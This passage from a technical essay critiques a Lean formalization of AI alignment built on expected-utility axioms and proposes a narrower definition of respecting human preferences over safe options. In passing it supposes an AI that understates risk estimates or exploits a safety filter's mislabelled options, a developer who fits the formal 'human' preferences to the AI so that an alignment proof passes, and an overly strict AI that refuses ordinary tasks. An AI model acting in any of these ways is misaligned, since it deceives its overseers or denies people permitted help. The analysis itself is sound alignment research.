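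Requiring continuity only when p ≻ q ≻ r fixes this problem. Every expected-utility maximiser, including the human in the example, then satisfies the axioms again, and the other clauses can be judged separately.

### A safety clause that excludes nothing

The safety clause is vacuous, because any AI with complete preferences satisfies it, including one that ranks ruin above everything else. For any lottery p that gives a catastrophe a positive probability, the clause requires some lottery q with `A q p`. Li writes in the appendix that this means "there exists some other lottery q that the AI prefers over p", and that this ensures the AI will avoid choices that risk catastrophe. But `A q p` is weak preference, and the formula allows q to equal p. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so q = p always works.

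The obvious correction is to require a strictly better q, as the gloss suggests. For an expected-utility AI, the strict version requires only that no catastrophe be among the AI's most preferred outcomes. No lottery can have a higher expected utility than the best outcome, so if a catastrophe is the best outcome or ties for best, no q is strictly better than getting that catastrophe for certain, and the clause fails. If every catastrophe is worse than the best outcome, then any lottery with some chance of catastrophe is also worse than the best outcome, and the clause holds.

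Suppose an AI's utilities are 1 for the cure, 0 for tea and 0.9 for ruin. It satisfies the definition because it prefers the cure to any lottery that includes ruin. But it would choose ruin over tea, and also over the careful project, which has an expected utility of only 0.2 for this AI.

The clause fails to protect anyone here because q can be any lottery over X, including one nobody has offered. If the AI has to choose between tea and ruin, a better option that isn't available doesn't stop it from choosing ruin. A useful safety clause has to constrain how the AI ranks the options it may have to choose between.

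The most demanding version would make every lottery with no chance of catastrophe strictly better than every lottery with some chance. This conflicts with the rest of the structure, because an expected-utility agent that prefers the cure to tea will accept some small chance of ruin to get it. The human in the example values a 99.9 percent chance of the cure and a 0.1 percent chance of ruin at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 990 = 9, well above tea. An AI that satisfies `utility_represents` can obey this version only if it is indifferent between all safe outcomes, which would make it of little use because it would not care whether anyone gets the cure.

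None of these versions gives the bound that Li describes. A bound on catastrophic outcomes would be a number, such as a maximum probability, and the only number in the clause is the 0 in `p x > 0`.

### A deference clause that runs backwards

The deference clause compares two lotteries indirectly, by way of all the lotteries r that each one matches or beats. Its premise, `∀ r, H p r → H q r`, means that whatever p is at least as good as, q is at least as good as too. This looks complicated but has a simple equivalent if H is transitive and ranks every lottery as at least as good as itself:

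- If the premise holds, let r be p. The human finds p at least as good as p, so the human finds q at least as good as p.
- Conversely, if the human finds q at least as good as p, and p at least as good as r, then by transitivity the human finds q at least as good as r. That is the premise.

The deference clause therefore reduces to `∀ p q, H q p → A p q`. Whenever the human finds q at least as good as p, the AI must find p at least as good as q. In the appendix, Li explains the clause as the reverse, saying that if humans prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r, the AI should prefer p to q. That rule is sensible, but its premise would be `∀ r, H q r → H p r`, and the printed formula swaps p and q.

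In the example, the human prefers the careful project to the bold one. With the bold project as p and the careful project as q, the premise holds, so the clause requires the AI to find the bold project at least as good. An exact copy of the human violates this requirement. An AI with the human's utilities negated (−10 for the cure, 0 for tea and 990 for ruin) satisfies it, with an expected utility of 94 for the bold project and −2 for the careful one. This AI also satisfies the clause for every other pair of lotteries, because negating the utilities reverses every comparison.

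Denti's result shows that a one-directional rule leaves an AI with either the human's exact preferences or total indifference. The printed clause imposes such a rule on the reverse of the AI's ranking. So if the human's preferences satisfy the axioms, the clause admits only an AI with exactly opposite preferences and a totally indifferent one. Swapping p and q in the premise replaces the opposite AI with one that shares the human's exact preferences, but still admits the indifferent AI.

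Four AIs are enough to show how the clauses behave for the human in the example, with ruin marked as a catastrophe.

| AI's utilities for cure, tea and ruin | Continuity, as printed | Safety, as printed | Safety, strict | Deference, as printed | Deference, turned round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, −990 (copy of the human) | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| −10, 0, 990 (the human negated) | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
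| 0, 0, 0 (indifferent) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 1, 0, 0.9 (picks ruin over tea) | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The corrections interact. If continuity and the safety clause are corrected but the deference clause is not, no AI can satisfy the definition for this human, because the deference clause allows only the human's opposite and the indifferent AI, and the strict safety clause excludes both. With all three corrected, only the exact copy satisfies the definition. Like the human, it is willing to take a 0.1 percent chance of ruin for a near-certain cure. The safety clause doesn't affect this willingness and only excludes the indifferent AI.

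### The missing human

Li notes in a code comment that the human's preferences "may not satisfy rationality axioms". That is realistic, but the deference clause behaves strangely when the human has no ranking for some lottery p, so that `H p r` is false for every r, including p itself. The premise of the printed clause then holds for every q, so the AI must find p at least as good as every other lottery. If the clause is reversed, p must instead be at the bottom of the AI's ranking. If the human has no opinion about any lottery, either version forces the AI to be indifferent between all of them. Requiring H to rank every lottery as at least as good as itself would remove this problem, because the lack of a ranking between p and the other lotteries would then leave the AI unconstrained.

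A larger problem is that H, `humanPrefs`, is a field, so the person who builds the instance fills it in along with the proofs, and nothing requires them to use the preferences of any actual human. `isCatastrophic` is a parameter, so anyone who states that an AI satisfies the definition has to name the catastrophes in the statement.

Even with all three corrections in place, a developer can take the AI with utilities of 1, 0 and 0.9 and set `humanPrefs` to the AI's own ranking. The AI then agrees perfectly with "the human", the strict safety clause holds because the cure is still its favourite, and Lean accepts the instance. The same method works for any expected-utility AI whose favourite outcomes are not catastrophes. The developer has proved that there could be a human with whom this AI would be aligned, which is true of nearly any AI. If H were a parameter, like `isCatastrophic`, the statement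 would have to specify which human it is about.

### A reward-learning axiom that proves anything

Li next formalizes reward learning, in which a system infers a utility function from people's choices. A `RewardModel` structure has two fields: a utility function, and a preference relation `pref` that compares lotteries by their expected utility. A dataset is a list of pairs of lotteries, with the preferred one first. Li then states that a model trained on good enough data satisfies the vNM axioms, but the code declares this as a project axiom and does not prove it.

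The axiom is false. The expected-utility comparison in `pref` is only a default value, and Lean lets anyone who builds a `RewardModel` replace it. Someone could build a model in which `pref p q` is true only when p gives a cure with certainty and q gives tea with certainty, and a dataset that contains only that pair.

| Part of the axiom | What it requires | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| `datasetCoverage` | The dataset has at least one pair. | It has one. |
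| `consistentPreferences` | No pair also appears in reverse. | The reverse pair, tea over cure, is absent. |
| `modelFitsData` | The model ranks the first lottery in each pair at least as high as the second. | It ranks the cure above tea. |
| `IsPrefRel`, the conclusion | The model's preferences are complete and transitive. | They are not complete, because the model does not even find tea at least as good as tea. |

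Under the axiom, the three conditions imply the conclusion, but here the conditions hold and the conclusion is false. A contradiction implies every statement, so anyone can prove that every AI is aligned, or that 0 = 1, in a Lean file that includes this axiom. The kernel would accept those proofs, and `#print axioms` would show that they depend on `reward_learning_vnm_compliant`.

The axiom is also unnecessary for models that keep the default `pref`. These models compare lotteries by comparing two real numbers, and the order on the real numbers is complete and transitive, so a short proof would establish the conclusion without any data. Changing `pref` from a field with a default into a definition would turn the axiom into a theorem, but an uninformative one, because it would hold for a model with random utilities as well as for one that had learned a person's values.

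The three conditions are also weaker than their names suggest. `datasetCoverage` is a simplified implementation, according to its comment. The comment on `consistentPreferences` includes "no cycles", but the code checks only for direct contradictions, so a dataset that ranks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea passes. Each pair is supposed to record a strict preference, but `modelFitsData` requires only a weak one, so a model that assigns 0 to every outcome fits any dataset. `IsPrefRel`, which according to its comment checks for the vNM axioms, leaves out continuity and independence. The agent that cares only whether a cure is possible would satisfy it, although no utility function reproduces that agent's preferences.

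Li labels several parts of this code as placeholders, including the function meant to construct a utility from a preference relation, which returns 0 for every outcome. The surrounding prose refers to coherence theorems named `learned_reward_transitive` and `learned_reward_complete`, and to a procedure, `certify_learner`, that issues formal certificates, but the listing contains none of them.

The listing on safe exploration, which concerns agents that learn by trial and error, has a sounder safety condition. Every action to which a policy gives positive probability must have a safety value at or above a threshold. This can exclude some policies once the safety values and threshold are fixed. But both are fields, as `humanPrefs` was, so a developer can set them all to 0 and any policy passes. The accompanying lemma is meant to show that safe policies preserve the vNM axioms, but its proof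 only uses a field that already contains the conclusion. The heading of that part of the paper mentions "bounded regret", a limit on how much worse the agent does than it could have done, but the listing never defines regret.

### What stands

Much of the decision theory is sound or needs only small changes. Li's theorem `utility_based_independence` states that for any utility function u, any lotteries p, q and r, and any α with 0 < α ≤ 1, p has at least the expected utility of q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r has at least that of αq + (1 − α)r. The proof is short. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the parts:

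$$\mathbb{EU}(\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r,\, u) = \alpha\,\mathbb{EU}(p,u) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{EU}(r,u)$$

The term for r is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. Dividing by α, which is positive, then leaves the original comparison. If a coin toss decides between a project and tea, the human's expected utilities for the careful and bold projects change from 2 and −94 to 1 and −47, so the careful project still ranks higher. The theorem compares expected utilities directly and does not mention `PrefRel`, so the faulty continuity axiom does not affect it.

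The equivalence between Li's split independence axiom and the usual two-way one also still holds, because its proof uses only completeness and independence. The argument that two utility functions for the same preferences differ only by a positive scaling and a shift still holds too, because it relies on both functions representing the preferences, not on continuity.

The main existence theorem needs more work. With the standard continuity axiom, the lemma about mixtures has to treat ties separately, with weight 1 if q ties with p and weight 0 if q ties with r. When q lies strictly between p and r, Li's argument works unchanged because each use of continuity has the strict premises it needs. The appendix gives Lean code for constructing the utility and for some of its properties, but only outlines the final steps, which show that the utility reproduces the preferences. Those steps are standard,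 and Parsert and Kaliszyk had already carried them out in Isabelle.

### What a witness would have caught

The paper's one concrete example is an "oracle" that compares lotteries over four technology stocks and always answers "true". Li labels it a placeholder, and its comment reads "Always prefer the first option by default". But the oracle answers "true" both for p against q and for q against p, so it is indifferent between all the lotteries. The code then adds a further axiom that the oracle satisfies the preference axioms.

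That assumption is true, and Li could have proved it, because the printed axioms allow only one preference relation, total indifference. Any more realistic oracle would have exposed the problem. Comments in the code give sample utilities of 0.85 for Apple, 0.72 for Microsoft and 0.65 for Google, but the construction as printed returns 0 for every stock, which is correct for an indifferent oracle.

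The definition therefore had a witness all along, and a check that looked only for some instance would have found nothing wrong. The useful test is to build an instance from a case the author has in mind. For the human in the example, continuity with p and q both equal to the cure and r equal to ruin requires an α below 1 for which

$$10\alpha - 990(1-\alpha) > 10,$$

which simplifies to α > 1. Nobody could have completed that proof, in Lean or on paper. Li writes that the utility-based preferences satisfy all the axioms, but the listing offered in support proves only independence. An attempt at continuity would have failed at once. An attempt to show that an exact copy of the human is aligned would have failed at the deference clause, where one would have to prove that the human finds tea at least as good as the cure.

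The safety clause would have passed both tests because it excludes nothing, and so accepts every good example. Finding the flaw requires trying to prove that the definition rejects a bad example, such as an AI that ranks ruin first. An attempt to prove the reward axiom as a theorem would have exposed its fault.

Each of these checks takes a few lines of code. The Lean companion on additive preferences, *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026), which CitEc lists among Li's works, uses similar checks throughout. During development, those checks exposed a false predicate as well as the unsound axiom.

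## Respecting human preferences over safe options: a definition that works and its limits

Li's clauses were meant to govern how an AI ranks everything, including catastrophes. A narrower property requires the AI to agree with the human only about options that cannot lead to a catastrophe. One can state this property in a few lines and prove exactly which AIs satisfy it. But it places no limit on how the AI values catastrophes, so a designer has to deal with them separately, and every way of doing so has a drawback.

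### Building the definition

The human in the running example has utilities of 10 for the cure, 0 for tea and −990 for ruin. The careful project is safe because it leads only to the cure or tea. The bold project is unsafe because it leads to ruin with probability 0.1. An AI that copied the human's whole ranking would also copy the human's willingness to accept up to a 1 percent chance of ruin to get the cure instead of tea. One reason not to want this is that people have plenty of practice choosing between ordinary outcomes but none choosing between different chances of extinction.

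The definition needs a condition on strict preference as well as weak preference. If it required only that, for any safe p and q, the AI finds p at least as good as q whenever the human does, an AI that is indifferent between all options would satisfy it, as it does Li's deference clause.

| Lean-style notation | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| `def Safe (cat : X → Prop) (p : Lottery X) : Prop :=` | For a given choice of catastrophes, a lottery p is safe if |
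| `∀ x, cat x → p x = 0` | it gives every catastrophe probability zero. |
| `def RespectsSafe (cat : X → Prop) (H A : Lottery X → Lottery X → Prop) : Prop :=` | For given catastrophes, human preferences H and AI preferences A, the AI respects the human over safe options if, |
| `∀ p q, Safe cat p → Safe cat q →` | for any two safe lotteries p and q, |
| `(H p q → A p q) ∧` | the AI finds p at least as good as q whenever the human does, and |
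| `(H p q ∧ ¬ H q p → ¬ A q p)` | the AI does not find q as good as p when the human strictly prefers p. |

`RespectsSafe` takes H as an input, whereas Li's structure has it as a field, so anyone who claims that an AI satisfies the definition has to name both the human and the catastrophes.

If the human cannot compare two safe options, neither half of the definition applies and the AI may rank them in any way. If the human can compare every pair of safe options, the two halves together require the AI to rank them exactly as the human does. If the AI found p at least as good as q and the human did not, the human would strictly prefer q, and the second half, with p and q swapped, would rule out the AI's ranking.

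### Which AIs satisfy it

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to set A equal to H, which works for any H and any catastrophes. In Lean-style notation, the proof is `fun p q _ _ => ⟨id, fun h => h.2⟩`. Its first part returns the assumption `H p q`, and its second part extracts `¬ H q p` from the assumption `h`.

That witness shows only that the definition is consistent. A more useful one is an AI that maximises expected utility and differs from the human. Suppose a utility u represents the human's preferences over safe options. Choose any positive number a and any number b, and give the AI the utility v(x) = a·u(x) + b on every safe outcome x. Give it any utility at all on catastrophes. A safe lottery p gives catastrophes probability zero, so they drop out of its expected utility:

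$$\mathbb{EU}(p,v)=\sum_{x\ \text{safe}} p(x)\,\bigl(a\,u(x)+b\bigr)=a\,\mathbb{EU}(p,u)+b$$

Because a is positive, the AI ranks safe lotteries exactly as the human does. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, the AI's utilities are 1 for the cure and 0.5 for tea. Its expected utility for the careful project is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which equals 0.05 × 2 + 0.5, where 2 is the human's expected utility for the project.

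No other expected-utility AIs qualify. A safe lottery is in effect a lottery over only the safe outcomes. If the AI agrees with the human about all safe lotteries, u and v represent the same preferences over them, so by the uniqueness part of the vNM theorem, v is a positive rescaling of u plus a shift on the safe outcomes.

With only two safe outcomes, the definition requires the AI to prefer the cure to tea, but with a third it can require more. Suppose a treatment that relieves the symptoms has utility 4 for the human, who is therefore indifferent between it and a 40 percent chance of the cure with tea otherwise. The AI must then give relief a utility of 0.7. An AI that gave relief 0.9 would still rank the three outcomes in the right order, but it would choose relief over a 60 percent chance of the cure with tea otherwise, which has utility 0.8 for it. The human would take the gamble,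 so this AI does not meet the definition.

### What the definition leaves open

An AI that assigns a value of 10 to ruin, 1 to the cure and 0.5 to tea satisfies the definition. When offered every option in the example, it chooses ruin.

| AI's utilities for cure, tea and ruin | Respects the human over safe options | Choice from tea, the careful project, the bold project and ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, −990 (copy of the human) | Yes | Careful project |
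| 1, 0.5, −999 | Yes | Careful project |
| 1, 0.5, 10 | Yes | Ruin |
| 0, 0, 0 (indifferent) | No | Any of them |
| −10, 0, 990 (the human negated) | No | Ruin |

The definition rejects the indifferent AI and the human's opposite, so it isn't vacuous. But no test that uses only safe options could separate the first three rows. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a more general model, where catastrophic outcomes remained possible even in toy examples where researchers could enforce strong alignment guarantees. It also allows for an optimistic reading, in which such results show that catastrophic goals can pass a test but not that they are likely to arise. Similarly, the example of the AI that values ruin at 10 doesn't show that such an AI is likely, but passing the test is no evidence that an AI isn't like this.

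Counterintuitively, marking more outcomes as catastrophic weakens the definition, because fewer lotteries count as safe and the AI has to agree with the human about fewer of them. If a developer also marks tea as catastrophic, the only safe lottery is the certain cure, and even an AI with the opposite of the human's preferences satisfies the definition. If the developer marks every outcome, there are no safe lotteries and the definition is vacuous.

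One might try to close the gap by calling a lottery safe if its chance of ruin is at most some small positive threshold t, instead of exactly zero. But if both the human and the AI satisfy the vNM axioms, the AI must then agree with the human about every lottery. Suppose we mix each of two lotteries p and q, however dangerous, with tea, giving p or q a weight of t. Both mixtures have at most a chance t of ruin, so the AI must rank them as the human does. By independence, mixing in tea does not change how either agent ranks p and q, so the two must also agree about p and q themselves. The AI that values ruin at 10 fails this definition because it prefers tea with a 0.0001 chance of ruin to certain tea.

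The drawback is that any positive threshold forces the AI's preferences to match the human's exactly, including the human's attitude to ruin. With a threshold of zero, the definition doesn't constrain how the AI values ruin. The result also depends on the human having reliable preferences about tiny probabilities.

### Why absolute safety conflicts with continuity

A designer who wants neither a copy of the human nor an AI that likes catastrophe might return to the strictest version of Li's safety clause, which ranks every lottery with some chance of catastrophe strictly below every safe lottery. This rule conflicts with expected utility because it violates the continuity axiom whenever there are two safe options of unequal value and one catastrophe.

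Suppose the safe options are the cure and tea, the cure is better, and the catastrophe is ruin. Tea is safe and ruin is risky, so by the rule tea is better than ruin. Since the AI ranks the cure above tea and tea above ruin, continuity implies that, for some probability α strictly between 0 and 1, a gamble that gives the cure with probability α and ruin otherwise is better than tea. But this gamble has a positive chance of ruin, so by the rule it is worse than tea, which is a contradiction.

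Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, call the rule "Safety First" and prove that it also conflicts with the form of continuity that requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. No mixture of the cure and ruin is exactly as good as tea, because any chance of ruin makes the mixture worse than tea, and a mixture with no chance of ruin is just the cure, which is better than tea.

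The proof doesn't use independence, so giving up that axiom would not help. It assumes that the AI values some safe options more than others, since an AI that is indifferent between all safe outcomes can follow the rule. It needs much less than the full rule, because refusing every chance of ruin, however small, in the single choice between the cure and tea is enough to violate continuity.

Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* considers an ordinary case for continuity. Someone who has dropped a £5 note may cross the street again to pick it up, although a car might kill them on the way. Most people accept some risk of a terrible outcome for a tiny gain. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) argues that even if taking such a risk is reasonable, refusing it may be reasonable too. The continuity axiom would have to forbid the refusal, and the street example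 doesn't show that it should.

Stefánsson tries to keep continuity only for easy cases, where the three outcomes are close in value, but finds it hard to confine it to them. Suppose a planner ranks outcomes by the number of deaths and will accept some chance of one extra death for a slight improvement. Suppose the planner is also indifferent between that chance of one death and some smaller chance of two, between that and a smaller chance of three, and so on. Then the planner will accept some chance of everybody's death for the same slight improvement. The argument uses transitivity of indifference but not independence.

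The planner can break the chain by refusing the exchange at the point where catastrophe begins. If that point is 1,000 deaths, the planner will accept a chance of 999 deaths for a minor convenience, but no chance of 1,000. Where to draw this line therefore matters a great deal, even though the outcomes on either side of it are almost alike.

Stefánsson also describes a planner who risks catastrophe for a large enough gain but never for a small one. This is closer to how many people think, but an AI that satisfies independence can't have these preferences. Accepting even one gamble on catastrophe would put catastrophe on the same scale as the safe outcomes, and every smaller gain would then justify some smaller risk.

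### A large finite penalty

The least disruptive response is to keep continuity and give ruin a very low utility. Suppose an AI's utilities are 1 for the cure, 0.5 for tea and −999 for ruin. It satisfies `RespectsSafe`. A gamble that leads to ruin with probability ε and otherwise to the cure is worth

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 1-999\,\varepsilon = 1-1000\,\varepsilon,$$

which is more than tea's 0.5 whenever ε is below 0.0005. The AI accepts any risk of ruin under 1 in 2,000 to get the cure rather than tea. The human's limit is 1 in 100, so the AI is 20 times as cautious and will sometimes refuse on the human's behalf. If the cure came with a 0.2 percent chance of ruin, the human would want it and the AI would choose tea.

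This approach gives the kind of theorem that Li's safety clause lacked, with a numerical bound on the risk of ruin and a one-line arithmetic proof. A lottery over these three outcomes with a chance ε of ruin is worth at most 1 − 1000ε to the AI, so whenever tea is on offer, the AI never chooses an option with more than a 0.0005 chance of ruin.

The bound fails if the AI can gain more than the proof assumes. If an outcome worth 100 to the AI is available, such as a cure for every disease, the AI will accept a 9 percent chance of ruin to get that instead of tea. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) simulates a small world in which an agent brings water to thirsty people and also earns a reward for a task of its own. Balogh finds that a fixed penalty for harm can work when the agent's own values are bounded and the penalty is large enough, but that no fixed penalty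 works for every size of reward.

Even with bounded values, no single penalty reproduces absolute refusal. If every option had either no chance of ruin or at least a 1 in 1,000 chance, the penalty of 999 would be enough to keep the AI from ever choosing a risk of ruin over tea. But real probabilities can be arbitrarily small. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), a paper on robot route planning, makes the general point that a single number can encode a strict order of priorities when costs are whole numbers, but not when they vary continuously.

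An agent trained with a penalty may not behave like an ideal maximiser of the penalised score. *LexiSafe* (2026) trained agents on recorded data with separate costs for crashing and for speeding. Raising the weight on crashes from 10 to 5,000, with the weight on speed held at 1, did not reliably reduce violations. A method that trained on the objectives one at a time, in order of priority, was safer throughout. The theorem about 0.0005 is about the preferences A, and a heavy penalty in training does not guarantee that the trained system has them.

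### Dropping continuity

If absolute safety and continuity conflict, one can drop continuity. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have an expected utility, but that utility is a list of numbers instead of a single number. The agent compares two lists by their first numbers and moves to the next only if those tie, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. Such utilities are called lexicographic, and also non-Archimedean because no amount of a lower-ranked good adds up to a higher-ranked one.

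Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough if there is one catastrophe, the Safety First rule holds, and preferences over safe lotteries satisfy continuity. Each safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the catastrophe gets (−1, 0). A lottery's first number is then minus the probability of catastrophe.

| Lottery | First number | Second number | Rank |
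|---|---|---|---|
| Careful project | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Tea for certain | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cure with a 1 percent chance of ruin | −0.01 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Bold project | −0.1 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Ruin for certain | −1 | 0 | 5 |

This AI satisfies `RespectsSafe`, because all safe lotteries tie on the first number and the second orders them as the human does. It also ranks every risky lottery below every safe one. The two properties are therefore compatible, and only continuity had ruled out having both.

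*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that some instructions need this kind of priority. Its example is an instruction to shut down, but the reasoning is general. If an AI gets a fixed bonus for respecting a constraint, the bonus has to outweigh everything the AI could gain by breaking it, and when the values of its tasks add up, that gain grows with the number of tasks. In the running example, an AI that performs 10,000 tasks could gain 5,000 in total by getting the cure each time instead of tea, which is about five times the penalty of 999. Offered a single gamble between 10,000 cures and ruin, the AI would accept a 45 percent chance of ruin rather than settle for 10,000 cups of tea.

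Making the bonus infinite doesn't work either. Infinity plus 3 is no larger than infinity plus 2, so the AI could no longer rank two tasks that both respect the constraint. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives a medical example. A doctor has three drugs for a fatal disease, with a 20 percent chance, a 1 percent chance and a minute chance of a fatal reaction. If a death has infinite disutility, all three drugs have the same expected utility and the doctor may pick any of them. A lexicographic utility avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of death first, so the doctor picks the safest drug.

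The argument from many tasks is weaker than the title of the paper by Benavoli and colleagues suggests. It shows that a designer cannot fix a bonus in advance without knowing how much the AI might gain. If the designer can bound the total gain, a finite bonus is enough to make the AI follow an instruction that it can only obey or disobey. A finite penalty for ruin is not enough even when gains are bounded, because the probability of ruin can be arbitrarily small. But this matters only if the designer wants the AI to refuse every risk of ruin, however small.

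That refusal is also the main drawback. Any difference in the first number, even in its tenth decimal place, overrides any difference in the second. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot told to take the car and fetch coffee. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a strict ban on killing could forbid the trip. Almost no real action has exactly zero chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and two actions almost never have exactly the same chance. An AI with these preferences would therefore choose almost entirely by minimising the probability of ruin. The second number, which represents everything the human wants, would hardly ever affect its choices. The AI would still agree with the human over safe options, but that agreement would hardly ever affect what it did.

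The Isabelle and Lean proofs of the vNM theorem also don't apply to this AI, because they assume continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues note that lexicographic optimisation remains difficult and that goals which can never be traded off may be uncommon in practice. But they prove that in the standard model of step-by-step decisions, such an AI always has a fixed, non-random plan that is best from every starting point, as an ordinary reward-maximiser does. An AI that must keep an expected cost below a limit may have no such plan and may need to randomise.

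### Restricting the menu

The AI's preferences can also stay the same if something else removes the dangerous options before it chooses. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives a two-step rule for this. The system first discards every action that violates a hard constraint, such as one on severe safety risks or privacy, and then picks the remaining action that scores highest on softer preferences such as helpfulness and style.

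With this rule, we can prove a theorem about any AI that satisfies `RespectsSafe`. Suppose the menu contains at least one safe option, a filter removes every unsafe option, and the AI picks a remaining option that it ranks at least as high as all the others left. Then its choice has no chance of catastrophe, and the human doesn't strictly prefer any other safe option on the menu. If the human did, the AI would strictly prefer that option too, by the second half of the definition, and would not have made that choice. The theorem holds for the AI that values ruin at 10. From tea, the careful project, the bold project and ruin, the filter leaves tea and the careful project, and the AI picks the careful project, as the human would.

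The theorem is useful only if its first assumption holds, that a safe option exists. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes the difficulty for moral rules without exceptions, such as a rule never to break a promise. Any action might break a promise one has forgotten, so if the rule forbids every action with some chance of breaking a promise, it forbids all actions. But a rule that forbids only actions certain to break a promise forbids almost nothing, because people are almost never certain.

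Balogh's agent uses a learned measure to score each action from 0 to 1 according to the harm it may lead to, with higher scores being safer. A veto removes actions that score below one half. If no action passes, the agent may choose only among those with the highest score. The measure has to look ahead. In one case, a thirsty person needs a drink within two steps and the water is poisoned. Giving the water is harmful, and waiting a step looks harmless but leaves no time to help safely, so only replacing the water at once passes the veto. When Balogh removed the lookahead, avoidable failures appeared. With lookahead, and with the measure protected during later training, the networks completed 486 test episodes without avoidable harm. The test world is tiny, and the guarantees cover only situations that the designer has declared in advance.

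The approaches choose differently from the same menus. In the table below, neither the lexicographic AI nor the AI behind the filter particularly values ruin. The filter removes options with more than a 0.0001 chance of ruin.

| Options on offer | Penalty, with ruin at −999 | Lexicographic | Menu limit of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, or the cure with a 0.0001 chance of ruin | Cure | Tea | Cure |
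| Tea, or the cure with a 0.001 chance of ruin | Tea | Tea | Tea |
| Tea, or something worth 100 with a 0.01 chance of ruin | The thing worth 100 | Tea | Tea |
| The cure with a 0.01 chance of ruin, or with a 0.2 chance | The 0.01 chance | The 0.01 chance | Nothing left without a fallback |

Large rewards cannot override a filter, but the AI may still prefer the options the filter removes. If the AI values ruin at 10 and the filter mislabels one dangerous option as safe, the AI will pick that option over all the others. Combining a filter with a penalty is therefore better than using either alone, because an AI that dislikes ruin has no reason to look for the filter's mistakes.

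### How small risks add up

A threshold above zero keeps the menu from emptying, but a limit on each decision is not a limit on all of them. If each decision carries a chance t of ruin given that nothing has gone wrong before, the chance of ruin at some point in n decisions is

$$1-(1-t)^n.$$

With t = 0.0001, this is about 1 percent after 100 decisions, 9.5 percent after 1,000 and 63 percent after 10,000. A widely used system might make 10,000 decisions in a few seconds.

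An AI need not use the whole risk allowance each time. An AI with the human's utilities takes a risk only when the gain seems worth it. But the AI that values ruin at 10 picks a cure with a 0.0001 chance of ruin over a certain cure, so it will use the full allowance whenever it can. For this AI, 63 percent is a realistic forecast.

Huemer uses criminal trials to make a related point. Suppose it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. A court that demands absolute certainty can never convict anyone, but one that accepts less will almost certainly punish someone innocent over enough trials, even if every verdict meets its standard. More generally, a threshold can permit each of two acts, whether or not the other is done, and still forbid doing both.

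A risk budget for the whole period avoids this paradox, because whether the AI may take a risk then depends on the risks it has already taken. Limiting the chance of ruin to one in a million per decision keeps the total chance over 10,000 decisions to at most 1 percent, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances. This bound is easy to prove in a proof assistant and doesn't assume that the risks are independent. But somebody has to choose the period and count the decisions of every copy of the AI, and a busy system may use up its budget while people still need the system.

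The exact wording of the threshold matters as well. Smith considers a rule that ignores outcomes below a tiny probability threshold, so that a person who drives to the pharmacy to treat a friend's headache, with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, does nothing wrong. But Smith warns that such a threshold could bring down the whole framework. In Smith's example, one pill in a pile of 10 million is lethal and the rest cure headaches. A threshold of 1 in 5 million permits giving the friend a pill. But if the outcomes are listed by which pill the friend takes, each has a 1 in 10 million chance, so the rule ignores every possible outcome. Smith ends by proposing to ignore outcomes because they would be abnormal, not because they are improbable.

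A formal definition can contain the same mistake. `∀ x, cat x → p x ≤ t` limits the probability of each catastrophe separately. If an author splits ruin into 100 kinds, a lottery can give each kind a probability of t and still pass, though the total probability of ruin is 100t. The intended definition limits the sum of these probabilities to t. The two formulas look almost alike, agree when there is only one catastrophe, and would both pass a proof assistant's checks.

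### Who marks the catastrophes and supplies the probabilities

The user of the definition supplies `cat`, and Lean would accept a version in which tea is the only catastrophe. In practice, developers draw such lines. Anthropic, for example, keeps a list of hard constraints for its Claude models, which includes never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. It explains that bright lines make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. Unlike these constraints, which concern what the model does and which a developer can often check by reading a transcript, `cat` concerns what happens in the world, so a developer has to know the consequences to check it.

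Balogh's designer fixes the list of harms before training, and the agent cannot change it. This protects the list from the agent's own reward, but any mistakes in it also stay in place. An omission is more dangerous for the menu than for the ranking. If the list leaves out a new kind of catastrophe, the filter lets it through, but `RespectsSafe` still requires the AI to rank it as the human would, provided the human has an opinion.

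The probabilities are a harder problem, because a lottery already contains them. The theorem about the filter is about the true chance of ruin only if p holds the true probabilities; otherwise it is about somebody's estimate. If the estimated chance of ruin is 0.00005 but the true chance is 0.001, the option passes a limit of 0.0001 even though its risk is ten times that limit. With a limit of exactly zero, an option passes only if the estimator rules out ruin completely, which an honest estimator can almost never do.

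If the AI both supplies the estimates and makes the choice, an AI that values ruin at 10 has a reason to understate them, and no theorem about its ranking of lotteries would reveal this. A separate estimator removes that motive but can still be wrong. Balogh's agent assumes the worst when it does not know where an action leads, which is prudent in a world with a few people and a glass of water. In a larger world, where the consequences of most actions are uncertain, the same assumption would again leave no options that count as safe.

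## Human preferences as an input to the proof

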